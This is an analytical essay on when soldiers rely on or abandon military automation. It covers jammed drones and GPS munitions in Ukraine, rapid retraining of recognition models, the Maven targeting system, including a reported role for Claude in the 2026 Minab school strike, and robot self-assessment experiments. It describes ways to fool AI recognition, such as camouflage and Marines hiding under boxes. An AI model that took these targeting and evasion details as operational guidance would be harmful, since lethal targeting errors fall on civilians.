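According to CSIS, target recognition fails in fog, rain, snow, darkness, and dense streets, and against decoys such as inflatable tanks. CSIS also says the software can recognize decoys and camouflage that fool people. These claims can both be true, because a model trained on recent decoys may spot them better than a tired pilot until the enemy builds a new kind.

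Bad weather also severely limits ordinary drones. A senior Ukrainian officer said that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers at a time could slip into the city of Pokrovsk in rain or fog, compared with no more than ten in other conditions, according to ISW's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk*, which covers the autumn of 2025. Trench Art, a website on military affairs, argues that guided drones have changed this, and cites a battalion of the 1st Azov Corps whose drones picked out vehicles in poor visibility. This example shows that guided drones can do so, but not how often they succeed, and a vehicle is much easier to recognise than a few men on foot.

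Some limits are fixed before take-off. Kostiuk and colleagues explain that developers tune each guidance system to a particular airframe and that crews cannot swap it in the field. Teams choose a day or night sensor, and software for chasing vehicles, intercepting aircraft or diving onto a target, according to the mission they expect. If the mission runs into the night, or the target turns out to be a helicopter instead of a convoy, a working drone may be useless for the new task. The crew can recognise this without technical knowledge, as long as someone tells them the mission has changed.

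### Satellite-guided weapons and the moving limit

The best-documented damage from jamming has been to GPS-guided artillery shells rather than drones. Ukrainian crews fired Excalibur, an American 155-millimetre shell, at targets about 15 to 24 miles away. According to confidential Ukrainian assessments reported by The Washington Post in May 2024, more than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but within months fewer than one in ten did. The assessments were based on direct observation of where shells landed.

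According to New York Times reporting relayed by Kyiv Post, the study covered nearly 3,000 shells fired from December 2022 to August 2023, and the hit rate fell from 55 percent in January to 6 percent in August. Kostiuk and colleagues put the starting rate at 70 percent, but they base this on an interview, so the lower figure is safer. The final rate is also uncertain, because crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and many of those landed unobserved. The cost of each successful strike reportedly rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million, a sixfold increase that does not quite match the ninefold fall in accuracy.

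Kyiv Post doubts that jamming alone made the shell less effective. Crews may have entered poor target coordinates or skipped steps in programming it, and nobody has published what counted as a hit. Some Western shells that do not use GPS also became less effective, which supports this doubt, though the reasons remain unclear. But several GPS-guided weapons became less effective in the same period, and jamming is the obvious factor they shared.

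An artillery commander in the 45th Brigade said his men gave up on Excalibur in early 2023, but other units evidently kept firing it into August. The hit rate alone does not settle whether this was misuse, because ordinary shells also miss at long range and a valuable target may justify many attempts. But at roughly $100,000 a shell, as the August figures imply, a one-in-19 chance of a hit is hard to defend for most targets. A senior official described a similar pattern with HIMARS, a launcher for GPS-guided rockets, saying that crews increasingly fired its expensive rockets at less important targets after jamming had made them ineffective.

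Kyiv still considered those rockets effective overall. Jamming could push them 50 feet or more off target, which might not matter at an ammunition depot but would put a rocket meant for a pontoon bridge into the river. The same rocket under the same jamming could therefore be accurate enough for one target but not another.

The limits of JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, shifted in both directions during 2023. Ukraine first used it in February, and its accuracy dropped within weeks. The makers supplied a version more resistant to jamming in May, but the Russians stepped up their jamming, and the hit rate reached its low in July. The rate still exceeded 60 percent for much of the year, so a unit that gave up on JDAM in July would have discarded a useful weapon.

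Fixing the Ground-Launched Small Diameter Bomb took far longer. Ukraine received the weapon in early 2024 and soon withdrew it because jamming made it inaccurate, according to Euromaidan Press, citing Reuters. In March 2025, after an upgrade and 19 test firings, the bomb was about to return, according to Ukrinform's *U.S. to resume shipments of long-range bombs to Ukraine*.

Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026), published on 3 December, reports that Russian guided bombs became significantly more accurate during 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming. Researchers attribute the improvement to better satellite-navigation equipment. A Ukrainian commander who relied on jammers to protect a position in 2025 might therefore find that they no longer work.

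### Staying with manual control

There is weaker evidence that units withheld guided drones where they would have helped. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it contracted for that year. The share was small mostly because factories could not supply more. By October 2025 DroneXL was calling last-stage guidance "fairly standard" on FPV drones. But a month later Pavlov and Hunder counted dozens of systems, some of them installed in thousands of drones, when Ukraine and Russia were each making several million drones a year. Most units probably knew the technology but had it on only a minority of their drones.

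Cost is a weak reason to reject machine-vision guidance. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module costs $50 to $100. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone without the module costs $500. A $100 module then pays for itself if it raises the success rate by a fifth, from 10 to 12 percent for a new pilot or from 40 to 48 percent for a good one. If the interview figures are even roughly right, the module raises the success rate by much more than that, though it may not in thick fog.

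Training time is an even weaker objection, because pilots can learn the guided mode in half an hour to a day, far less than manual flying takes. A better objection is installation time. The company ZIR needs several weeks, and up to a month, to fit its system to a new type of drone, and the jamming at the front may have changed by then.

Early failures probably did the most to make soldiers wary. Breaking Defense reported that after more than four months of front-line testing, the first AI-assisted drones on either side had made no measurable difference. A unit that tried one then was right to reject it, but would have been wrong to keep rejecting such drones for that reason once better versions arrived. Trench Art dates their large-scale use to 2025 for small drones and 2026 for larger fixed-wing ones. Pilots would not be able to tell from a drone's appearance that it worked better than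 the earlier ones.

Many units keep the pilot in control another way, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so have no radio signal to jam. *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these now make up 70 percent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to fly, but the pilot sees the target until impact and can still turn away. Choosing a cable drone is therefore disuse of machine-vision guidance only if a guided drone would have done better on that mission. The 70 percent figure also casts some doubt on Trench Art's view that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem.

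Soldiers and developers are also holding back from fuller autonomy. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the guidance company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that his firm was not pursuing it, and pointed to how long Tesla has worked on self-driving cars. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a National Guard developer who uses the name Walrus said that both sides already have more autonomy than they widely use, and predicted that adoption would grow within 18 months. Front-line soldiers told Kostiuk and colleagues that they were cautious about swarms, in which many drones coordinate among themselves, because of unreliable communications and extra cost. Ukrainian units typically fly three to eight such drones together, so the technology still looks immature and the caution seems reasonable. None of these accounts describes a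 crew that had a working guided drone but flew by hand and missed as a result.

### How a unit learns that something has stopped working

William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that soldiers fighting for their lives will try a new weapon three times "and then they just throw it aside". How sensible that is depends on how often the weapon should hit. A shell that hits 55 percent of the time will miss three times in a row only about 9 percent of the time, while one that hits 6 percent of the time will do so 83 percent of the time. Three straight misses with a shell expected to hit 55 percent of the time are therefore good evidence that something has changed. But a new pilot who normally hits with one drone in ten will miss three times in a row 73 percent of the time, so three misses are almost no evidence of a change.

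These calculations treat each shot as independent, but shots through the same jammer are correlated. Three misses over one village may be due to a jammer there, and so be weak evidence of how the weapon would perform ten miles away. With guided drones, jamming that cuts the pilot's control can also cut the video, so the crew may never learn whether the software kept tracking its target unless another drone is watching.

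Units also learn from pooled records. According to The Washington Times (2025), crews upload footage of strikes to Delta, the military's data network, and officials check each hit and award points that units exchange for new equipment. This must produce an excellent record of successes, but it gives crews much less reason to upload failures, and both are needed to calculate a success rate. A commander who saw only verified hits could miss a fall in accuracy until hits became scarce.

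How soldiers' feedback reaches manufacturers varies widely. Skydio, an American company, sent its X2 reconnaissance drone to Ukraine in 2022 with a radio designed to military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. Russian jamming defeated the radio. The company says it had warned of the weakness, and its staff then made more than 30 visits to Ukraine while developing a replacement. The Ukrainian officials who reported Excalibur's problems to Washington said they got no response, although an American official said fixes sometimes came within hours or days.

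Testing before use can catch some failures that would otherwise make missions fail. In 2024 Ukrainian forces tested the V-BAT, an American reconnaissance aircraft, against seven powerful jammers at a test range before sending it deep into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery. Such a test is a better basis for trust than the manufacturer's claims, but it covers only the jamming that the testers could reproduce. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute estimated that a new weapon stays at peak efficiency for about two weeks before countermeasures appear, and that a radio lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacement.

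### Modifying machines between engagements

If the limit changes that quickly, an army can try to adapt the machine just as quickly. West, Keene and colleagues, in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, written for the Australian Army Research Centre, propose making this a regular military function. They define tactical adaptability as changing a system between engagements in response to what the last one revealed, and distinguish it from flexibility, which is choosing among options planned in advance. They point out that soldiers are already free to change their tactics but not their equipment.

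West and colleagues give instructive examples, but with little documentation. In 2022, Russian troops adopted new camouflage that confused the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. Soldiers and volunteer programmers retrained the software on new pictures and sent out a patch within days, which reportedly restored detection. West and colleagues take this from secondary accounts and give no detection rates from before or after the patch. In an American exercise, Marines evaded an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and hiding under cardboard boxes. West and colleagues argue that retraining would have stopped them the next day. It might have stopped those tricks, but the Marines could have thought of others, just as Patriot crews who rehearsed the errors of 2003 still struggled with new ones.

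Under the proposal, a deployable team of technicians would deliver updates within 24 to 72 hours. The team would collect mission data, retrain models, swap hardware modules and test changes in simulation before loading them. Commanders could approve changes within limits agreed beforehand. In Australia, a joint electronic-warfare unit already does something similar for aircraft, routinely issuing new files on enemy threats.

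West and colleagues name five obstacles to modifying robotic systems in the field in the Australian forces. No unit is responsible for this work, and there are no uniformed specialists who could build the updates. Classification, limited bandwidth and incompatible systems keep mission data from the people who need it. Software changes must go through certification designed for slow, central releases, and doctrine includes no process for making them at the front. Certification is the hardest obstacle to judge, because part of the delay comes from the checks that make an update safe.

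West and colleagues consider adaptation during contact unrealistic with current technology. Even if this scheme worked perfectly, a commander whose mission changes halfway through would still have to decide whether to trust the version already on board.

### Whether updating outruns testing

Quick testing is often good enough for common failures. If new camouflage keeps a drone from detecting its targets, a few dozen flights will show whether a patch has fixed the problem, and replacing the old version risks little because it already works poorly. Ukraine has tended to favour speed for this reason. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* describes simplified rules for adopting new equipment alongside programmes for testing prototypes.

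Testing for rare, dangerous failures takes many trials. If an army will accept a guidance model only if it locks onto the wrong kind of object, such as an ambulance, less than once in 100 attempts, testers need about 300 runs in a row without such an error to be 95 percent confident that the model qualifies. Nobody can fly that many realistic trials in three days for every patch. Even 19 successes in 19 shots, the number of test firings for the upgraded ground-launched bomb, would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 15 percent.

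Replaying recorded footage through the new model could measure its errors cheaply, and the simulated test environments that West and colleagues want would help. But recordings show only what the enemy did before the latest change. An update that helps a model find better-hidden soldiers will also probably make it mistake more civilians and bushes for soldiers, and a test that counts only the soldiers found will miss those errors. Developers therefore update models faster than they test them for the errors that matter most to people who are not the target. Whether a retrained weapon needs new legal approval depends on national and international rules.

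West and colleagues also note that improvised patches may leave drones of the same type running different software. A pilot who has seen one drone fail may later refuse a patched one, or fly an unpatched one into the same jamming because a colleague's worked. His trust can follow the drone's real reliability only if he knows which software version it runs.

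## Targeting software from Project Maven to the 2026 Iran war

The American targeting software known as Maven is a decision-support system. Unlike a guided drone, which steers itself through the last part of an attack, Maven recommends or ranks targets, and people approve the strikes. Its users must therefore judge when to rely on a recommendation and when to check it further, rather than when to switch between manual and automatic fire.

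The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone video. Google worked on it until employees protested, and Palantir, an American data-analysis company, later took it over. The name now usually refers to Palantir's Maven Smart System, which also draws on intelligence records and helps staff build lists of targets. Such a system can misread an image or pass on an outdated record. The published accuracy tests cover misread images, but an outdated record seems to have led to the worst known targeting error of the 2026 war with Iran.

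### Why recognition fails on unfamiliar pictures

Developers train an image classifier on thousands of labelled pictures of, say, missile launchers and trucks, until it can tell them apart by whatever differences the pictures contain. These include features of the launcher itself, such as the outline of its tube, and incidental features of the pictures, such as the camera angle or the pale sand around the vehicle. Snow hides outlines, cloud reduces contrast, and a launcher seen from directly above may look like a plain rectangle, which leaves the classifier with few of the cues it learned. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, call such changes "context shifts" and warn that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data.

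*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an extreme example from a 2021 Air Force test. The testers first gave an experimental program data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. They then switched to another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said the program was then right about 25 percent of the time but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test does not show which change reduced the program's accuracy. One general's remarks are weak evidence for exact percentages, but the gap is too large to be explained by rounding.

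Confidence can stay high because of the way many classifiers calculate it. The program gives each possible label a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With only two labels, the stated confidence in the better-scoring one is:

*confidence* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

Here *d* is the gap between the two raw scores. Suppose a clear picture of a launcher scores 4.0 as a launcher and 1.8 as a truck. The gap is 2.2, so the program reports 90 percent confidence. A strange picture that resembles neither vehicle might score −1.0 and −3.2. Both scores are much lower, but the gap is still 2.2, so the program still reports 90 percent. The percentage depends on how much better one label fits than the other, but an officer can easily mistake it for a measure of whether either label fits at all.

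This undermines the safeguard of having staff double-check any identification below, say, 80 percent confidence, because after conditions change, few identifications may fall below that threshold. Checking a sample by hand works better. If the software is right 90 percent of the time, an analyst who checks ten of its identifications will find five or fewer correct only about once in 600 attempts. If its accuracy has dropped to 25 percent, that will happen 98 percent of the time. But the analyst needs another way to know what the ten objects were, which may be difficult in war.

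More pictures would also help, but it is far harder for an air force to photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side than for a carmaker to photograph pedestrians. Developers increasingly generate artificial training pictures instead.

### Maven's published accuracy

The Maven team sent its first product, which recognised objects in video from ScanEagle drones, to the Middle East in December 2017. After a week of combat trials it could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed lower accuracy. According to Military Times, the data showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility.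 People often repeat the lowest figure as a result for snow, but Military Times does not limit it to snow.

The two tests may have used quite different objects and pictures, so the drop from 80 to 60 percent does not show that Maven got worse. The gap between 60 and 84 percent also does not show whether a commander should use the software, because analysts can reach 84 percent only on pictures they have time to look at. If these figures were the share of tanks found, and analysts had time for only half the imagery, the analysts would find 42 percent of all the tanks, while software that scanned everything would find 60 percent. This advantage might disappear in bad weather, though the analysts would presumably do worse as well. A single accuracy figure also combines missed tanks and false detections, which have very different consequences for people living nearby.

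These figures are out of date, because image recognition has since improved a great deal. No comparable figures for the version that American forces used in 2026 appear to be public.

More recent public tests concern planning. In 2025 the Air Force tried AI programs that drafted plans of attack much faster than its staff could. Breaking Defense reported that the programs made subtle mistakes, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* includes an example from a general who described the tests, in which a program might pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A plan can therefore fail because of the weather even if the software has recognised every object correctly. Experts also take longer to find subtle errors than absurd ones, so they may need more time to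 review the plans even though the software drafts them faster.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives a similar number, but for targets the software suggested on the first day. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or roughly a third of the first day's total.

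An expert named Jones told Fortune (2026) that strikes of this speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. He may well be right, but nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the same staff could have handled with older methods.

Maven was reportedly using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder says Claude suggests targets. Officials told The New York Times that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers (also published in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*). The two accounts may differ mostly in wording, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer accepts it.

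### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which were lawful targets. The school building had once been part of the Guard's base, and Just Security dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that an American airstrike with two cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other counts put the death toll above 170. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary American military inquiry had also found the United States responsible. The evidence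 for American responsibility is therefore strong, although the United States has not officially admitted it.

The explanations are less certain because they come mostly from unnamed officials, but they agree that the intelligence was old. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its database entry.

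The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, the imagery's age is a poor explanation of the failure by itself, because a picture from 2019 would show the site at least three years after it was separated from the base. The analyst in 2019 evidently saw enough to raise a doubt. The failure seems to have come more from what the military did with the picture than from its age.

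Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to reverify old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site for attack and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much, which would be automation bias.

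Earlier accounts blamed people instead. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably reflected a common human error. Semafor made the same claim more bluntly in its title, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The later accounts deserve somewhat more weight because the review had gone further by then, though the people involved may have had reasons to spread the blame. The two versions also conflict less than they appear to. If the database listed the school as a naval facility, Maven repeated that label, and an officer accepted it without checking further, then a person made the error by relying on software that was working as designed.

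Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Its denial is compatible with most of what the officials said. If the alerts that CNN's sources described appeared in Maven itself, they would support Palantir's denial, because the software would have warned its users. The denial does not settle whether Maven should have recommended a site whose record nobody had verified for years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web (2026).

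As of 26 November, the Pentagon had published no findings, according to Newsweek. Members of Congress say that the general leading an independent review submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. Lawmakers publicly demanded its release in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that senior officials meant to hold it until after the 3 November elections.

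On this evidence, Maven's old accuracy scores have little to do with Minab. Even a program that correctly recognised every building in the picture could not have shown who was inside the one at Minab. Its users took that information from a record.

### Whether speed alone can make the software unreliable

Maven cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, according to Bloomberg's sources. Staff could use the time they save to check each site more carefully, or they could use it to approve more sites. To see what this choice does, let *N* be the number of recommendations in a day, *w* the share that are wrong, and *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch. The number of wrong targets they approve is:

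*N · w · (1 − c)*

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Recommendations a day | Share wrong | Errors that reviewers catch | Wrong targets approved a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 90% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 50% | 2 |

If the list grows from 100 sites to 1,000 and hurried reviewers catch only half the errors instead of 90%, they approve fifty times as many wrong targets, even though the software has not changed. Speed alone can therefore take a decision-support system outside its viable envelope, which includes the crew and the time they have. To offset the weaker checking, the software would have to make one-fifth as many errors per site.

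The strike on Minab fits this pattern only in part. A building next to a naval base does not move, and Semafor's sources said the complex would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list the United States had compiled over decades. The military had years to check it. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which carries a report by The Independent, says planners reportedly added hundreds of locations to the target lists in the weeks before the war, which would have left more to review just as the deadline approached.

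Even then, the military could probably have found time for a basic check if commanders had considered it important. Spending ten minutes comparing each of 1,000 sites with a recent picture would take about 167 hours, which 14 analysts could cover in one 12-hour shift. Ten minutes is a guess, and some sites would need much longer, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. CNN's sources, who spoke of "expediency", evidently thought that the military had chosen to skip the check.

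Reviewers who consulted only the same database would have found the same wrong label however much time they had, much as a second Patriot radar affected by the same interference adds nothing to the first. They needed a separate source of information, such as a new picture or a map of local schools.

Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* attributes the strike mainly to the Air Force's obsession with tempo, and argues that nobody took the time to check the old data against recent satellite pictures. Haste very likely contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the record had gone uncorrected through years of much slower work. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to do it.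 By this account, the mission changed from hunting a few people at a time to striking a whole state, while the organisation that maintained the target records stayed small.

### Protecting civilians before the final decision

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on the Minab strike. If he is right, the strike had the safeguard that people call for in most debates about autonomous weapons.

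CNA (2018), an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US Navy, had argued that this was the wrong focus. Drawing on studies of real operations, it reported that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. Humans made the decision in each case, and CNA concluded that requiring a human decision in future would not remove the danger.

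CNA preferred to do this work earlier. From 2009, international forces in Afghanistan paid more attention to civilians when planning operations and used surveillance to learn the "pattern of life", meaning what people in a place normally do. Soldiers then had fewer judgements to make under pressure during an operation. CNA found that civilian casualties fell without any apparent harm to the missions. Commanders changed several policies at once, so it is hard to say how much any single measure achieved, but the result is evidence against the common assumption that protecting civilians must make a force less effective.

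Software could do some of this earlier work. CNA recommended using machine learning to analyse patterns of life, improve estimates of collateral damage and anticipate harm to services such as water and power. It also argued that if autonomous weapons proved less likely than other weapons to hit the wrong people, using them might become a "feasible precaution" under the laws of war. Banning or habitually avoiding them could then be a form of disuse that leads to more civilian deaths. The argument depends on comparative error rates that nobody had measured.

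CNA was less convincing about where to begin. It suggested starting with environments where civilians are rare or easy to identify, and named air defence as one of them, but the 290 people aboard Iran Air 655 died in an air defence engagement.

Some evidence suggests that American forces had tools that could have flagged the school and did not use them. The best example is the alerts that CNN's sources described. If staff dismissed them, they made both errors on the same target, relying too much on the software's recommendation and too little on its warnings. How unreasonable this was depends partly on how often the alerts appeared. The Decoder reports that some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. If most Iranian records were equally old, most would have set off an alert, and staff might have stopped noticing. They could still have prioritized alerts for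 buildings close to homes and streets.

Semafor's sources described another tool, a closer comparison of images by computer. Reviewers look over targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can request the comparison if they notice something odd. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab. Because this tool also depends on a person first becoming suspicious, it may fail on the sites that a busy reviewer takes for granted. Some targeting experts now propose automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a human reviewer. This would work without anyone being suspicious first, but the Los Angeles Times report presents it as a hope for the future, so its absence in February was not a failure to use an existing tool.

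The Pentagon had also launched a wider strategy in 2022 that called for more thorough planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were, but the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year, though some of them may have worked on it and had reason to think well of it. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike, and connected this with staff cuts. An analyst with a current map of civilians would have had a good chance of noticing a school, so the cuts probably did more damage than leaving any software unused.

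American military doctrine includes target vetting, a review of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the attack, but it is not known whether it used the vetting process. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the military had plainly not taken all feasible precautions.

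### Whether retraining solves the problem

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues more broadly that AI works well in business because companies have plenty of data from stable, repeated activities and largely agree on what they want. War often lacks both conditions. Enemies hide, deceive and change their methods, so old data no longer describe them. Commanders and politicians also disagree about aims and acceptable risks, so the software has no settled judgement to work from.

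Developers can retrain the model. Ukrainian programmers, for example, reportedly updated their drones' software within days of encountering new Russian camouflage. Retraining works when failures show up quickly and someone can correctly label the new images. Camouflage meets both conditions fairly well, because crews see their drones miss and can photograph the targets they missed.

Neither condition held at Minab. The error became visible only after the missiles had landed. Retraining a model the week before with labels from the target database would have repeated the error, because the database listed the school as a naval facility.

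This supports Lindsay's emphasis on institutions but not his emphasis on war. The school had been separate from the base for about a decade, and an American analyst had noticed the change seven years earlier, in peacetime. The data was wrong because two offices had unconnected databases, not because an enemy had deceived them, and a determined organisation could fix that. Lindsay may therefore be too pessimistic here, because schools, hospitals and power stations are among the more stable things in a war, and software could keep track of them far better than it can predict what an enemy will do. Probasco and colleagues similarly distinguish predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models are lacking.

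His point about judgement is harder to answer. Suppose an officer counts destroying a real naval building as a gain of 1 and hitting a civilian building by mistake as a loss of 9. Striking is then worthwhile only if the chance that the target is genuine exceeds 90 percent. If the loss is 99, the chance must exceed 99 percent. Better data can improve the estimate of that chance, and retraining can bring a model's stated confidence closer to how often it is right, but neither determines whether the loss should be 9 or 99. An officer who chose a figure for raids against a few insurgents may need a different one on the first day of a war against a state, when the target list is far longer and families may still be sending their children to school.

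## Experiments on whether people can tell when to rely on a machine

Investigators can learn from an accident what one crew did with one machine, but they cannot rerun the Minab strike with the same staff and better software. In an experiment, researchers can give many people the same task, change one thing and count the errors. A fair test has to count both kinds of error, as with Patriot crews. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that researchers must check whether people catch the machine's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone.

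### A robot that re-estimates its chances

A supervisor's job would be easier if the machine gave a warning when conditions worsened. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) equipped a small wheeled robot with software that estimates how well a drive will go, repeats the estimate when something unexpected happens and shows the result to a supervisor. The supervisor can then steer by remote control or let the robot drive itself.

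Before the robot sets off, the software runs the planned drive ten times in a simulator that contains every obstacle it has on record. The supervisor chooses a limit, such as finishing within 60 seconds. The software then works out the average amount by which the runs beat the limit, *U*, and the average amount by which they miss it, *L*, and turns the ratio of the two into a score between 0 and 1. The printed formula could never give a score below 0.5, but the robot did receive lower scores, so the software presumably takes the logarithm of the ratio first. In that case the score is roughly:

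*score* = *U* / (*U* + *L*)

If eight of the ten runs finish 10 seconds early and two finish 20 seconds late, *U* is 8 and *L* is 4. The score is then about 0.7, which the screen shows as "good confidence". A score below 0.25 appears as "very bad confidence". Long delays count for more than short ones, so the score differs from the chance of success, which is 80 percent here.

These simulations took about 46 seconds, too long to repeat constantly, so a much quicker check runs every second. It compares the robot's actual position with the range predicted for that moment and calculates the probability of a position at least as unlikely as the real one. A result near 1 means that the robot is about where the software predicted, and a result near 0 means that it is somewhere unexpected. If the result falls below a threshold, the software runs the full simulations again from the robot's current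 position, including any obstacles it has detected since. With a threshold of 0.05 and a standard deviation of one metre in the predictions, a new estimate is triggered when the robot is about two metres from its expected position. A higher threshold gives more accurate estimates but takes up more mission time.

The quick check worked well in the laboratory. Over 20 drives in each condition, it averaged 0.91 when the software had a record of the sandbags on the route, 0.60 when it had no such record, and 0.26 when a box unexpectedly blocked the way. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023), which describes an earlier version, reports that the method can also detect when a task becomes easier. That matters for disuse because a supervisor who has taken control needs to know when to give it back.

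The 2024 work contains almost no evidence on whether supervisors chose better. The only supervisor was Conlon, in ten demonstration drives. Each time, a cardboard box blocked the robot, which stopped, and the screen showed "very bad confidence". Conlon steered around the box and returned control, the screen changed to "very good confidence", and he let the robot finish. Anyone watching the video could probably have done the same without the estimate. The robot's ability to do the task changed partway through, but the demonstration measured neither misuse nor disuse, and Conlon and colleagues say that full studies with users are still needed. A project page, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, describes a user study with 21 participants but gives no results.

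The delay also matters. A ground robot can stop for 46 seconds while its software calculates, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had at most a minute. Faster computers would shorten the delay. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) have since adapted self-assessment to uncrewed aircraft, which cannot always stop.

### Following the robot's advice

An earlier experiment with a simpler robot provides better evidence about users. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control or abandon the mission at any time. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris threw the robot off course in automatic mode. Most of the map stayed dark until the robot got close.

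Before some tasks, participants saw a rating of the robot's chances, from "very bad" to "very good". One group received ratings based on 100 simulations, while another received random ratings. The researchers also gave some participants a robot that drove well and others one that made half its moves at random.

Participants failed significantly less often with genuine ratings than with none. They took over more often when the rating was bad and left the robot alone more often when the rating was good, although their stated trust in the robot hardly changed. But they abandoned more missions when they had a rating, and some of those missions might have succeeded. The experiment is relevant to both misuse and disuse but does not count them separately. The robot's skill stayed the same for each participant, and no rating changed during a task.

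The pay scheme also makes the results harder to interpret. Participants began each task with five bonus points. They lost all five for a failure, three for abandoning the mission, and a tenth of a point for each manual move. Driving 30 squares by hand would therefore lose them three points, so automatic control earned more on average unless the robot was more than 60 percent likely to fail. Some participants kept using automatic control after a bad rating. Conlon and colleagues thought this might reflect a bias toward automation, but the participants may have been maximising their pay.

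People tended to follow a rating "regardless of its accuracy". They had to judge the robot's self-assessment instead of its driving, and they had little basis for doing so. The researchers did not test whether random ratings caused more failures than no ratings, which a commander would most want to know before installing such a display.

### When the robot's own estimate is wrong

Software assesses itself least reliably when its model of the world is wrong. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that the data behind a machine's self-assessment come largely from its own model of the task. If the model leaves out a ditch, the software will plan a route through the ditch and rate that route highly. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate themselves because they lack the knowledge to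 notice their mistakes.

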